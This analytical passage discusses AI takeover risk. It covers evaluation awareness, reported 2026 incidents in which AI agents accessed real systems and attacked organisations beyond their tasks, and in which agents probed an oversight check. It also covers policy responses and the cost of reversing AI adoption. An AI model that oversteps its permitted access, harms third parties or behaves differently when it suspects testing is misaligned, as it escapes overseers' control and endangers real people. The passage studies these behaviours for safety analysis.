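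In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This is the institute's figure, as given in a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which counts cases where awareness of a test appears to affect something the model does. Such cases appeared in 43 per cent of transcripts from the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models (cheema, 2026). In the same post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

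Suppose, as a worst case, that a misaligned model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in one run out of ten when it doesn't. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, testers would need 29 runs if it never suspected a test, but about 750 if it suspected one in 96 per cent of runs. In practice, a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. But without data on how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

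### The warnings of 2026

During 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had entered external computer systems. These incidents involved no robots or factories, so they only partly test the fifth premise, but they do show how quickly people notice a warning and what they do about it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth case, from January, which staff came across in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic disclosed it on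 9 September, about eight months after it happened, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The record of the January case had existed all along, but nobody had looked at it. Sharing data with an outside evaluator led to its discovery.

AISI disclosed its own incident faster, within about five weeks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest security tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It had resumed most of its work by 1 October.

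Agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that Greenblatt, Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. In findings METR published on 26 August, they concluded that the agents had been gathering information about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran.

People who agreed on what happened still disagreed about what it meant. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but gave invalid reasons. In repeat experiments, it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of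 misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, though one could also read it as confusion caused by an artificial test.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognising tests. The two explanations have almost opposite implications for safety.

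The incidents led to closer outside scrutiny. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Under terms Anthropic announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators*, six METR staff receive access like that of employees. The company can require narrow redactions but can no longer veto their reports. OpenAI announced in November that it would give four outside organisations places inside the company.

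Governments reacted too. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already announced in September that he would use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

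The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the proposal, which Burnham calls the Manchester Compact. Under it, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in. Developers would report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts would check how they manage those risks, and AI would serve the public good. Burnham is also setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

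Within four months of Anthropic's first disclosure, a head of government was calling for an international agreement on human control, which is faster than pessimists might have expected. But none of these measures requires a company to stop developing more capable AI, and the compact is still a proposal. If leaders agreed on it in November 2027, 14 months would have passed since Burnham announced the plan. In that time, the tasks AI can complete would have become about eleven times as long at the pace METR measured in 2026.

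The measures may also improve control more than detection. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI.

### Public response after Covid

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how AI will develop, but both doubt that the public will respond well. Christiano wrote in 2022 that there might be no "fire alarm" and no strong consensus about the danger until AI already posed a serious risk each year. Even if a consensus formed, he thought there was a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had put the chance of humanity rising to such a challenge at about even, but Covid made him less confident.

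Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that the world was, in a sense, "freaking out" about Covid. But he complained that politicians had not even discussed many steps he considered obvious, and that regulators worked at a leisurely pace. He expects them to react to AI in the same way.

Covid is also some evidence against this pessimism. Governments closed schools and borders within weeks, and companies developed vaccines within a year. People can respond on an enormous scale to a threat, though perhaps not with the measures that would help most.

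AI may be a harder case because the virus made people ill from the start, whereas automation might make many people richer for years before it hurt them. Christiano expects that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it.

Recent local votes on data centres support the idea that people notice a physical build-out and can act against it. By CNBC's count, American voters decided 41 such measures in November 2026, and Political Wire reported that they sided against the data centres in nearly every one. According to Capital B, opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. But they were not voting about an AI takeover, and a developer who loses a vote in one town can try another.

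Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly and effectively governments would respond if they thought an AI developer might secretly take over the world. After the events of 2026, it is hard to argue that governments will ignore AI, but it is still reasonable to doubt that they will act quickly enough or on the right problem.

### Reversing a change that people profit from

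If people eventually agree that AI has become too independent, they might still find it very expensive to go back. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that even replacing one AI chip with another can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers. A company that wanted to replace AI with people would first have to find them. If an industry stopped training staff and 5 per cent of its skilled workers left each year, it would have about 60 per cent of them after ten years and 36 per cent after twenty.

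Competition would make companies unlikely to give up AI voluntarily. If AI has cut a delivery company's costs by 20 per cent, giving it up would make its costs 25 per cent higher than those of rivals that kept using it. Few companies could survive that for long, so a government would have to require them all to give it up. Foreign competitors might still be exempt, and workers, shareholders and tax officials would have reasons to oppose the rule.

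Armies would face an even harder choice if they eventually become fully automated, as Cotra expects. A country that gave up its automated forces would be disarming while its rivals stayed armed.

Reversal is much easier if people prepare early. A grid operator can keep enough trained staff to run the system by hand, and a hospital can make sure its records work with more than one company's AI. These precautions are worth taking against ordinary failures too, so people could adopt them before agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But they cost money every year, and a firm under pressure to cut costs may drop them after a few years without an accident.

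The delays also add up. Suppose a warning sign takes eight months to come to light, as Anthropic's January incident did, governments need 14 months to agree on a response, and industries need two years to retrain staff and restore older systems. The total is almost four years. On Binder's slower path, industrial statistics would give about eight years' warning, which would be enough time. But Christiano expects AI to go from being confined to research to controlling everything in less than a year. In that case, people would have to start responding almost three years before AI moved beyond research.
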